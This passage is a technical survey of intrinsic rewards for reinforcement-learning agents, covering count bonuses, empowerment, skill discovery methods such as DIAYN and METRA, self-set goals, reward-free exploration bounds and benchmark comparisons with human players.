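Taïga and colleagues' results suggest first training an agent without a bonus, because a modern algorithm may not need one. If the agent never finds the reward, the choice of bonus depends mainly on whether states repeat, whether the environment contains noise and how hard it is to collect experience.

For a small environment with a list of states, counting visits to each state is the obvious choice. In a large simulated environment with little noise, random network distillation is a sensible starting point because it trains only one small extra network and works with any standard learning algorithm. If the agent can trigger random events, rewarding disagreement or learning progress is safer. Information gain with planning suits a physical robot, where reducing the number of steps justifies a lot of computation.

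| Reward | What it needs | When it fades | How failure looks in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | States that repeat | Slowly, with repeated visits (0.01 after 10,000) | Almost every count is 1 and the bonus stays near 1 |
| Pseudo-count | A density model that learns from one observation at a time | As similar observations accumulate | The bonus follows visual detail and ignores small but important objects |
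| Prediction error in learned features | An encoder, an inverse model and a forward model | When the next features are predictable | The error levels off above zero while the agent returns to the same few places |
| Random network distillation | A fixed random network, a predictor and well-scaled inputs | As the predictor learns familiar observations | The bonus is tiny everywhere from the start, or stays high wherever pictures keep changing |
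| Disagreement or expected information gain | Several models that start out different | When the models agree | The models agree early, but their predictions are poor and coverage is low |
| Learning progress | Current errors and an estimate of earlier ones | When the model stops improving, even if it could still learn more | The reward hovers around zero while errors remain high in predictable places |

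The logs should include a measure of coverage, such as the number of rooms or regions visited, because the bonus can look the same whether the agent has explored everything or stopped exploring. They should also record the bonus before any rescaling. Belikov describes a failure in which the algorithm rescales novelty within each batch of recent episodes. As the episodes become more alike, the rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain, so the bonus looks normal while the agent visits fewer and fewer places.

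## Rewarding control, varied skills and self-set goals

Most of the rewards in the previous section fade as the agent learns. Once a robot can predict everything in a room, those rewards no longer favor being on the open floor over being locked in a cupboard. The rewards in this section depend on what the agent can do, so they still favor the open floor, where the robot can do more.

### Mutual information

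Several of these rewards use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Imagine that someone sets a light switch at random. If the switch works, a glance at the lamp reveals its position, and the mutual information between the two is 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the switch isn't connected to anything, the mutual information is 0. If faulty wiring makes the lamp do the wrong thing 11% of the time, it is about 0.5 bits. In symbols,

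$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$ and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, once $X$ is known. The two forms are always equal, so the switch reveals exactly as much about the lamp as the lamp does about the switch. The expected information gain in the previous section was also a mutual information, between the identity of the correct model and the next observation.

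### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin and two colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005. It is the largest mutual information an agent can achieve between its actions and its later sensor readings. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv observe that sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a bank account all give their owner more options. They suggest that a general measure of options could guide behaviour wherever evolution has not supplied a more specific drive. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani use the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

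For $n$ actions in a row, starting from state $s$, the formula is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1, \dots, a_n)} I(A_1, \dots, A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

where $S_n$ is the state that the agent senses after the last action. Information theorists call such a maximum a channel capacity, because it is the most information that a sender can reliably get through a noisy line. The maximum makes empowerment a property of the situation and not of the agent's habits. An agent that always walks north has the same empowerment as one that wanders, if they stand in the same place.

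In a deterministic environment, the actions determine the final state, so $H(S_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_n)$ is zero and only $H(S_n)$ remains. That entropy is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

Take a large grid with four moves, north, south, east and west, where a move into a wall leaves the agent in place:

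| Position | States after one move | Empowerment | States after two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open cell | 4 | 2 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

From an open cell, two moves can take the agent to any of four cells two steps away in a straight line, to any of four diagonal neighbours, or back to its starting cell. In the corner, two of the four moves hit a wall and have the same result.

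In the middle row, the wall blocks one cell but gives the agent a way to stand still, so the agent has as many possible positions after one move as it does in the open. With "stay" as a fifth action, one-move empowerment is 2.32 bits in the open, 2 beside a wall and 1.58 in a corner. Salge and colleagues describe a 100-cell maze with these five actions, where five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the worst position to 5.52 bits (46 cells) in the best.

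An agent rewarded with empowerment therefore leaves dead ends for places with more routes, but it doesn't set out to explore. Salge and colleagues note that such an agent has no incentive to learn about the rest of the world if it has plenty of options where it is. For the same reason, it won't look for a user's goal that lies in a place with few options.

The choice of sensors matters as much as the choice of actions. In another of their examples, the grid contains a box that the agent can push. If the agent senses only its own position, empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box. If it also senses the box, empowerment is higher near the box, because two paths to the same cell may leave the box in different places. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice with a matrix that selects which parts of the future state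 count. The designer has to make this choice, as with a novelty reward.

The designer must also choose how many steps ahead the agent looks. Belikov gives an example in which a lamp lights only if two successive actions differ. When the agent chooses both actions at random, neither action alone provides any information about the lamp, so adding up the information from single steps gives 0 bits. The pair together determines whether the lamp lights, which gives 1 bit. Looking too far ahead also causes problems. With 100 moves in a small maze, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so all cells get the same reward and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. The calculation also becomes impractical, since five actions allow 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten.

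### A version that an agent can learn

The standard algorithm for channel capacity goes through all the possibilities, which rules out camera images. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with a lower bound that a neural network can learn. They start from the second form of mutual information:

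$$I(A; S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$$

The first term is how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is. The second is how uncertain that choice remains for someone who has seen the result. Nobody knows the true probabilities behind the second term, so an inverse model $q$, like the one in the curiosity module, learns to guess the action from the states before and after it. The bound is

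$$I(A; S' \mid s) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability with which the policy chose the action. On average, no set of guesses can score better than the true probabilities, so an imperfect network makes the estimate too low and never too high. When $q$ matches the true probabilities, the two sides are equal.

The expression in the brackets can serve as the reward for a single step. In an open cell, an agent that picks each move with probability 1/4 receives $\log_2 1 - \log_2 \tfrac14 = 2$ bits if $q$ identifies the move with certainty, and 1.49 bits if $q$ gives the correct move a probability of 70%. In the corner, the two blocked moves have the same outcome, so each gives a reward of 1 bit, while each free move gives 2, for an average of 1.5. This is below the corner's empowerment of 1.58 bits because the agent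 stays still on half its moves. Choosing each blocked move with probability 1/6 and each free move with probability 1/3 would raise the average to 1.58.

Mohamed and Rezende train $q$ to predict a whole sequence of actions, which gives the multi-step version of empowerment. Where they could still compute empowerment exactly, the learned estimate and the exact value led to matching behaviour.

Even with a perfect estimate of empowerment, two problems remain when actions are continuous, such as setting the force of a motor. An agent can raise its empowerment just by making larger movements, and without noise its empowerment is infinite, because a perfect sensor could distinguish infinitely many forces. Belikov recommends limiting the range of the actions and adding some noise to the observations.

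Belikov calls the other problem "camping on a toy". A dial that the agent can turn to any of 16 settings provides 4 bits per step, twice as much as an open cell in the grid, so the agent has reason to stay and turn the dial forever. The agent gets stuck as it would at a noisy television, but on something it can control rather than something it can't predict.

Belikov doubts that a better formula will solve this and proposes an experiment, not yet run, that changes the environment instead. Each action would use energy, and low energy would make the agent's movements unreliable, which would lower its empowerment. The agent would then have a reason to leave the dial and recharge, although its reward doesn't include energy.

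### Skills that a second network can tell apart

Empowerment leads an agent to places where it could do many things. Skill discovery trains it to do them. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced the best-known method, DIAYN, which maximises the mutual information between a skill's label and the states that the agent visits while using it:

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a label $z$ at random, for example a number from 1 to 8, and keeps it until the end.
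2. The policy receives the label along with each state, so it can behave differently for each label.
3. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state the agent reaches and guesses the label.
4. The policy earns a reward when the guess is good:

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

5. The discriminator trains on the true labels, and the loop repeats.

Here $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct label, and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that label. With eight labels, the reward is $\log_2 \tfrac18 + 3 = 0$ bits for a state that gives no information about the label and 3 bits for a state that reveals it with certainty. If the state makes the discriminator 99% sure of the wrong label, the reward is at most −3.6 bits. Training is cooperative because both networks do better when the skills are easy to recognise.

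The discriminator receives states but not actions because some actions have no visible effect. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup if the cup doesn't move. They also keep the probabilities of the labels fixed. An earlier method learned these probabilities and soon drew only a handful of labels, because skills that were already distinctive were drawn more often and got most of the training.

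With this reward, a simulated two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips. But the formula doesn't measure how different two skills are. A robot can stand still, hold its arm at a slightly different angle for each of eight skills, and earn the full 3 bits at every step, provided the discriminator can distinguish the angles. Shrinking every difference to a tenth of its size would leave the mutual information unchanged.

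Eysenbach and colleagues added a reward for acting as randomly as possible, to keep the skills apart. A skill that moves randomly has to stay well away from the others, or it will wander into states where the discriminator confuses them. But this separates skills only by as far as the random movements can carry the agent. Belikov describes an agent that starts at the centre of a disc and divides it like a pie, with one slice per skill. The agent can make every skill recognisable without going far from the centre.

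### Distance, rhythm and position

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, made distance part of the reward. Their method learns a map $\phi$ that turns each state into a point, under the rule that a single step can never move the point by more than 1. A skill is now a direction $z$ on this map, and the reward is the progress in that direction:

$$r = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big) \cdot z$$

The intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are added up, as they do with the potentials used in reward shaping, so an episode's total reward is $(\phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \phi(s_{\text{start}})) \cdot z$. Moving an arm to an angle the robot can reach in three steps can therefore earn at most 3, while walking to a place 200 steps away can earn up to 200. Because the map measures distance in steps, it also works with camera images, where pixel differences are a poor measure of how far apart two places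 are.

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) dispute the diagnosis. They show that METRA's way of learning the map comes close to maximising a bound on mutual information, and that its reward matches a mutual-information reward with a term that discouraged exploration removed. Their simpler method, which keeps mutual information, performed about as well as METRA on six simulated control tasks. So mutual information may not be the problem, but on either account the reward has to drive skills apart as well as make them distinguishable.

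METRA, by contrast, favours whatever covers the most ground, so a robot that runs on the spot earns no reward because it ends where it started. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by mapping states onto a circle. For a chosen number $L$, the map puts states that are $L$ steps apart on opposite sides of a circle with diameter $L$, so a full cycle takes $2L$ steps. The agent earns the most when the straight-line distance between consecutive points on the circle is $L \sin(\pi/2L)$. With $L = 10$ that distance is 1.56, and the agent learns a movement that repeats every 20 steps. Once the agent can reliably perform the slowest or fastest rhythm in its range, the program widens the range. Combined with METRA, the method produced a more varied set of skills than either did alone.

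*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent successor, GenDa, which addresses two further weaknesses. One is that the meaning of a skill drifts during training. The agent stores each episode under the direction it was following at the time, but the map later changes, so an episode labelled "east" may now lead north. GenDa relabels each stored episode with the direction in which it went according to the current map. With relabelling alone, a map that assigned every episode the same direction could score highly, so GenDa adds a term that spreads the directions out.

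The other weakness is that skills depend on where the agent learned them. A robot that always starts at the same spot may learn to walk east only from there. GenDa hides most of what the map already represents, such as the robot's position, from the policy, which then relies mainly on information about the robot's body. In tests on a simulated humanoid that started in random positions, a controller using GenDa's skills reached its goal 68% of the time, compared with 4% for METRA's skills. On a four-legged robot with a fixed start, the two methods were about equal, with 78% for GenDa and 81% for METRA, but random starts reduced these to 35% and 4%. Each figure is an average of only four training runs, though chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the humanoid's.

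*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) identifies a related problem with walls. Their layout affects the number of steps between two places, so skills that cover one layout well often fail in another. GenDa also keeps METRA's bias toward large movements, which its developers say makes delicate work with objects harder to learn.

Each of these methods has a built-in definition of what makes two skills different. *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) instead lets the user supply a function that rates the similarity of two skills from 0 to 1. The reward is the effective number of different skills. For two skills, this number is 1 if they are identical, 2 if they have nothing in common and about 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5. In a simple two-dimensional world, rating similarity by direction from the centre produced skills that moved outward in different directions, while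 rating it by how much ground a skill covers produced some skills that stayed in place and others that moved around widely. Both sets are diverse, and judging which is better requires some idea of the later tasks.

### Occupying states and occupying futures

A designer can also reward a single policy for visiting a variety of states, without using separate skills. State-visitation entropy is the entropy of $d(s)$, the share of time the agent spends in each state. The corresponding reward for visiting a state is $-\log d(s)$, which is large for states the agent rarely visits. If an agent spends 70% of its time in one room and 10% in each of three others, it receives a reward of 0.51 bits for a step in the first room and 3.32 bits for a step in any other. The entropy is 1.36 bits, and it would reach its maximum of 2 bits if the agent divided its time equally among the four rooms.

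Maximising state-visitation entropy resembles using a count bonus, but a count bonus shrinks everywhere as visits accumulate, whereas an agent that maximises entropy must keep moving for as long as it runs. It also differs from maximising empowerment. An agent that walks a fixed tour of 100 rooms has a state-visitation entropy of 6.64 bits, although its next room is always predictable. An agent that hops at random among four connected rooms has only 2 bits, but each hop has four possible results.

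Reaching every possible state is a poor aim when there are too many to cover. Park, Rybkin and Levine found that methods with this aim failed to cover the state space of a simulated four-legged robot, whose state consists of 29 numbers. Such a robot can keep finding new combinations of joint angles indefinitely without walking anywhere.

The maximum occupancy principle rewards variety in the whole future path, including the actions. It values a state by

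$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much variety in actions and in their outcomes counts. An agent that always has four moves and chooses evenly among them collects 2 bits per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, that adds up to 20 bits. If it falls into a pit where it can do nothing, it collects 0 from then on, so it has a strong reason to avoid pits, and to find food if hunger would leave it unable to move.

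*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) compares the maximum occupancy principle with empowerment in a grid of four rooms. The empowerment agent always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment, so once it reaches the best cell nearby it has no reason to leave. The maximum occupancy agent keeps moving because its reward depends on the options it uses rather than on how many it has.

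Three small machines bring out the differences. The first has a lever with two settings, the second a single button that tosses a coin, and the third two buttons that do nothing. If the agent uses each machine over and over, choosing evenly where it has a choice, the rewards in bits per step are:

| Machine | Empowerment | State-visitation entropy | Maximum occupancy, actions only | Maximum occupancy, actions and outcomes |
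|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever with two settings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Button that tosses a coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two buttons that do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only empowerment requires the agent to have a reliable effect. State-visitation entropy also rewards noise, and the maximum occupancy principle rewards fidgeting.

### Agents that set their own goals

In DIAYN, the label drawn at the start of an episode is something like a goal, because it determines what will earn reward. Lintunen likewise describes a goal as an extra input $g$ to the reward function, $r(s, a, s', g)$. A skill is then the policy for one value of $g$. An agent that chooses $g$ for itself is autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". In 2004 Luc Steels used the word for agents that look for challenges that are demanding but not overwhelming. In a 2022 survey, Cédric Colas and colleagues apply it to reinforcement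 learning agents that generate and pursue their own goals.

Such an agent needs a way to represent goals. The parcel robot from the first section might use target positions, pictures of a desired scene or sentences such as "the parcel is on the shelf". Colas and colleagues define a goal broadly, as a set of constraints on behaviour that the agent tries to respect, so "keep moving" also counts as a goal. The format limits which goals the agent can set. For example, a robot that can represent only its own position can't set itself the goal of moving a parcel.

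The agent also needs a way to pick goals. If it picks at random from all the goals the format allows, many will be impossible, such as a parcel inside a wall. Picking from situations it has already been in avoids this, but then it practises only what it has seen. A compromise is to prefer goals of medium difficulty. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, weighting each goal by $p(1-p)$ gives 0.25 to a goal that it reaches half the time, 0.09 to one that it reaches one time in ten, and 0 to goals that it always or never reaches. Learning progress, described in the previous section, can serve as the weight instead.

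Finally, the agent must score its attempts. If the goal is a position, the reward can be 1 within some tolerance of the target and 0 otherwise. If the goal is a picture or sentence, the agent needs a learned model to score the attempt, and it may find ways to score well without reaching the goal. These rewards are sparse, but a failed attempt can still be useful. If the robot aimed for one square and ended on another, the program can relabel the attempt as a success at reaching the second square, much as GenDa relabels its episodes.

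These methods don't determine which goals are worth pursuing. Achieving any goal gives a reward of 1, so this reward can't rank goals, and an agent that only maximized it would choose its current state as its goal. Rules based on difficulty or progress exclude goals that are currently trivial or hopeless for the agent, but not pointless ones. For example, a robot could spend years getting better at balancing a parcel on each of its corners without ever learning to put one on a shelf.

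Practice with enough varied goals could plausibly cover the useful ones in a small world, but in a large world the useful share may be tiny. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) reports a navigation problem in which none of the well-trained DIAYN skills reached the goal, because too many of the available states were different but not useful. This is a single environment, and DIAYN draws labels instead of choosing goals, but an autotelic agent has the same problem. Someone still has to narrow the choice, for example by limiting goals to the objects that people use.

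### Comparing the rewards

| Reward | What it needs to know | Behaviour it favours | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | What the possible actions lead to, or a network that infers actions from their results | Moving to places with many reliable options | The agent stays with one controllable object, or every place scores the same |
| DIAYN | The skill's label and a discriminator's guess | Skills that lead to recognisable states | The skills differ only in tiny details |
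| METRA | A map of how many steps apart states are | Skills that go far in different directions | The agent neglects slow, repetitive or delicate behaviour |
| State-visitation entropy | How often the current policy visits each state | Spreading time evenly over all states | The agent works through endless postures or watches noise |
| Maximum occupancy | The policy's own action probabilities, and those of the outcomes if they count | Varied movement that avoids dead ends | The agent fidgets, or seeks noise if outcomes count |
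| Self-set goals | A format for goals, a test of success and a rule for choosing | Reaching many different goals on demand | The agent practises goals that nobody needs |

DIAYN produces skills but doesn't determine when to use them, and empowerment has trouble looking far ahead. Belikov suggests addressing both problems by treating skills as the actions in the empowerment formula. With ten skills that last 50 steps each, three choices in a row cover 150 steps and give only 1,000 sequences to compare. Choosing one of the grid's four moves at each of those steps would give about $10^{90}$.

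## Training and judging an agent that has no task

An agent that trains on an intrinsic reward may earn more and more of it without learning anything useful. The agent that turns its dial forever, for example, collects plenty of empowerment. Researchers therefore usually judge task-free training by what happens afterwards, when the agent finally gets a task:

1. The agent trains on an intrinsic reward alone for a fixed number of steps.
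2. The researchers save a copy of what it learned.
3. They give the copy a task with an extrinsic reward and a short time to practise. Every new task starts from the same saved copy, so practice on one task can't help with the next.
4. They compare its score with that of a new agent that practised the task for just as long but had no earlier training.

The agent can start from a saved policy and adjust it to the task. With saved skills, it only has to learn when to use each one. A saved world model, which predicts what each action leads to, lets it practise in simulation. If the raw data covers the environment well, that data can be enough for a planner to maximise a reward written after the agent collected the data.

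### Exploring for any later reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data an agent needs to plan for a reward function it receives only after exploring. Their environment has $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. The agent first explores without seeing any reward. It then loses access to the environment and receives a reward function, which may be chosen to make the problem as hard as possible. Using only the data it collected, it must find a policy whose expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best.

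For each state and each step of an episode, the algorithm trains the agent for a while with a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. This produces a collection of policies for reaching different states. The agent then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it and records what happens, choosing a random action when it reaches the target state. A planner uses the records to estimate the transition probabilities and find a good policy for any reward function it is given.

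The algorithm can safely ignore states that are almost impossible to reach. With 100 states, 20 steps per episode and an allowed error of 0.1, it can ignore any state that no policy reaches at a given step more than once in 800,000 episodes. Ignoring such a state loses at most 20 points of reward in an episode where the agent would have reached it. There are 2,000 combinations of state and step, so ignoring them all would lower the expected return by at most $2000 \times 20 / 800{,}000 = 0.05$.

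Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed is

$$\frac{SAH^2}{\epsilon^2} \;\text{ for one known reward}, \qquad \text{at least } \frac{S^2AH^2}{\epsilon^2} \;\text{ for any later reward}$$

The extra factor of $S$ arises because the reward is unknown during exploration. With a known reward, the agent needs one number for each action in a state, the expected value of what follows, but if any reward might come later, it needs the probability of every possible next state. Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs about $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, which matches the lower bound except in its dependence on $H$.

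In an environment with 100 states, exploring without a reward therefore takes at least as many episodes as learning roughly 100 rewards separately. That could still suit a designer who expects to revise a reward many times, as most do. A weaker guarantee requires far fewer episodes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm that handles a set of $N$ reward functions with a number of episodes that grows with $\log N$ instead of the extra factor of $S$.

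These results apply to environments whose states can be listed individually. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the approach to larger environments with a suitable linear structure. The evidence for neural networks that learn from camera images comes from experiments.

### The 2021 benchmark and later results

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) turned the four-step procedure into the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*), which has three simulated bodies with four tasks each. A two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run and flip; a four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run and jump; and a robot arm has to reach four different positions. The agent trains without a task for up to 2 million steps, then practises each task for 100,000 steps. A score of 100% means the agent matches one trained only on that task for 2 million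 steps.

Laskin and colleagues compared eight intrinsic rewards, using the same learning algorithm for each. The rewards included the curiosity module, random network distillation, disagreement, DIAYN and two that favour visiting varied states. The best methods scored between 40% and 70%. When agents received exact positions and speeds, an agent without pre-training did about as well as most pre-trained ones. Pre-training was more useful when agents saw only camera images, probably because it also taught them to interpret the images. Even so, most methods scored 20–50% lower with images than with exact positions and speeds.

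A pre-training method that scored well would save experience when there are many tasks to learn. Training on each of the 12 tasks for 2 million steps takes 24 million steps, while pre-training each of the three bodies once and then practising every task takes 7.2 million. For a single task, however, pre-training uses more experience than training on the task directly, and on this benchmark it usually leads to a lower score.

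The most worrying result was that task performance stayed flat or got worse with longer pre-training in 9 of 18 comparisons. Laskin and colleagues suggest that better ways of adapting the agent to the task might solve part of the problem. The shrinking of novelty rewards during pre-training may also contribute. After 2 million steps, the saved policy favors whatever still earns a novelty reward, and it may have stopped doing ordinary things, such as standing up, that a task would need.

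Rewards for distinguishable skills, such as DIAYN's, did worse as a group than rewards for novelty or variety. Laskin and colleagues' procedure may have put the skill-based rewards at a disadvantage, because it adjusted the network with the task reward and had no special method for choosing among the learned skills.

The 2021 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports better results for agents that learn from images and combine intrinsic rewards with a world model. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), pre-training on a discounted form of empowerment sped up later learning on various tasks.

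Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trains an agent before it gets a task by giving it goals at the edge of its ability. The system chooses these goals using estimates of how well the agent will do after several attempts at a goal, so the agent practises adapting to unfamiliar goals. In a set of grid worlds, this training beat both DIAYN pre-training and learning from scratch, and the benefit carried over to new goals, maps and rules.

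### Curiosity alone in 54 environments

Researchers can also measure how much task reward an agent collects without training on that reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) did this in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents' only training reward was their error in predicting features of the next image.

As in the *Montezuma's Revenge* experiments described earlier, future intrinsic reward continued past "game over", here because the end of an episode can reveal information about the task. If death cuts off all later reward, an agent learns to stay alive whether or not it is curious, and in some games survival is enough for a high score. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent scores well with a constant reward of 1 for every step alive.

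Agents that used features from an inverse model scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents that used features from a random, untrained network did so in 70%. In *Breakout*, the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and each hit makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and harder to predict. When two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke. An agent trained on 2,048 simultaneous copies of *Super Mario Bros.* discovered 11 levels.

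Some curious agents failed to beat even random play. The scores also depend on game design. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers lead players through a series of new challenges, so score and novelty tend to rise together. A warehouse is not designed to reward novelty, so a robot seeking it there has no particular reason to deliver parcels.

In the study's one test of whether learning carries over to a new place, agents trained on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and then on other levels, with curiosity as their only reward throughout. Agents using inverse-model features benefited from the earlier training on both new levels reported, but agents using random features benefited only on the level that looked similar to the first.

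### Comparing agents with people

Any set of test tasks favours some kinds of exploration over others. People also explore without a task, so researchers have used human behaviour as another standard for judging agents.

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, recorded up to seven agents playing three Atari games and *Minecraft*, which gave them 26 combinations of agent and game. They shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, then measured how far the images that an agent saw overlapped with those that human players saw:

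$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{distinct images that both saw}}{\text{distinct images that either saw}}$$

For example, if people saw 1,000 distinct images and the agent saw 3,000, with 800 in common, the similarity is $800/3200 = 0.25$. The researchers calculated the task reward and three intrinsic measures from the same recordings, then checked how closely each tracked human similarity across the 26 combinations.

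| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the images seen | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1 |

The high correlation for entropy is partly a result of how Matusch and colleagues measured similarity. An agent that does nothing sees few images, so it has low entropy and little overlap with anyone. One of the seven agents did nothing, and it came last on every measure. The similarity score also ignores the order of the images and the actions that led to them. Because they measured existing agents, the table doesn't show how an agent would behave if trained to maximise one of these measures.

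In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let people and agents explore *Crafter*, a simplified relative of *Minecraft* in which players can gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 who took part had never seen the game before. Each could play for up to 20 minutes, with no stated objective and no visible score. The researchers counted how many of the game's achievements each player reached, such as making a wooden pickaxe and using it to mine coal.

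They also trained 13 agents on each of three rewards, for a million steps per agent. The rewards were for visiting varied states, for novelty and for the achievements themselves. Adults took only about 2,700 actions each but explored further than the agents with either intrinsic reward. The novelty agents did about as well as the children, but covered less of the map. People already knew about things like trees and axes, so better motivation doesn't explain the whole gap.

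Adults who reached more achievements also scored higher on entropy, information gain and empowerment. Among children, the link was consistent for entropy and empowerment but not for information gain, perhaps because they tried many actions that had no effect. Entropy rose quickly at first, then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that an agent might do best with entropy early on and empowerment later, but they haven't tested this and didn't train any agents on empowerment.

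These correlations also result partly from how the researchers measured empowerment. They described each state by what the player was facing, what they were carrying and any improvement in their health or supplies, so making a new tool creates a new state. They added up empowerment over all the states a player had experienced. A player who makes more tools will therefore tend to score higher on both achievements and empowerment, whatever motivated them.

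The agents trained to visit varied states had lower entropy on the researchers' measure than the other trained agents. The variety reward was based on the detailed game state, where a slightly different arrangement of trees counts as a change, but the measure ignored such details. A designer who wants an agent to explore as a person does may therefore need to work on how the agent represents the world as well as on the reward formula.

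Some children talked to themselves as they played, and those who stated goals more often ("I need meat!") reached more achievements per game (correlation 0.80). This fits the idea of agents that set their own goals, but the correlation is based on only ten children, and the more capable players may have had more goals to talk about.

People are also an imperfect standard. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, participants looking for rewards kept exploring a random region that contained none. A model based on novelty-seeking explained their choices better than models based on seeking surprise or information. An agent that copied people closely might inherit this attraction to randomness, known in reinforcement learning as the noisy-TV problem.

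### Judging by what the agent could have found out

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proposes judging an agent by whether its record of its experience could substitute for the experience it would have had by acting differently. This standard requires neither tasks nor people.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The agent's first action permanently puts the machine in one of two modes:

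- **Inspection:** the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then stays off.
- **Play:** the display stays on, and the agent never gets that answer. Two buttons control which digit appears, and a coin toss decides its colour.

The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, and it already knows how the display works.

Inspecting is strictly more informative than playing. An agent that inspects can produce a convincing record of play without having played. It chooses some button presses, works out the digits, tosses coins for the colours and copies in what it heard from the alarm. An agent that plays can't fake the inspection record in this way, because it doesn't know what answer the inspection would have given. If the alarm hasn't rung yet, it may ring later or never, and the agent's record is the same in both cases, so it can only guess.

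Viteri and colleagues measure the error of a forgery by the largest difference between the probabilities that the forged and genuine records give to any event, in the worst possible world. If a policy inspects with probability $s$, its smallest possible error in forging the inspection answer is

$$\frac{1-s}{2}$$

An agent that always inspects has an error of 0, and one that never does has an error of 1/2.

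They then worked out which policy earns the most from each intrinsic reward. This separates a flaw in the reward from the difficulty of learning to maximise it. Several rewards lead the agent to skip inspection:

- **Count bonus:** after inspection, nearly every observation is the same "nothing happened". Over 1,000 observations, the total bonus is at most about 64. An agent that keeps the display on and always presses the same button sees more variety and earns about 104.
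- **Surprise:** each coin toss on the display is worth 1 bit of surprise, however many the agent has seen. With the display off, there are no tosses.
- **Empowerment:** the agent's choice of button determines the digit, which is worth 1 bit each time. After inspection, the buttons do nothing.

Information gain gives no reward for the coin tosses, because they contain no information about which world the agent is in. Inspection scores higher than listening to the alarm over any fixed number of steps, and over unlimited time with any discount. With unlimited time and no discount, the two score the same, because listening eventually provides the same 2 bits on average and an undiscounted total doesn't depend on when they arrive.

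Some rewards for changing an agent's beliefs can make it prefer to learn less. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, described by four unknown bits. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain gives a reward of 4 for the first option and 3 for the second. A reward equal to the sum of the absolute changes in the worlds' probabilities gives 1.88 for the first option, but it gives 1 for each bit learned separately, which totals 3 for the second.

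| Reward | Example | Does the best policy choose the more informative option? |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | Alarm | No, over any fixed length of 64 observations or more |
| Surprise | Alarm | No, with any discount |
| Empowerment | Alarm | No |
| Maximum occupancy | Five states | Only a third of the time |
| State-visitation entropy | Three states | No |
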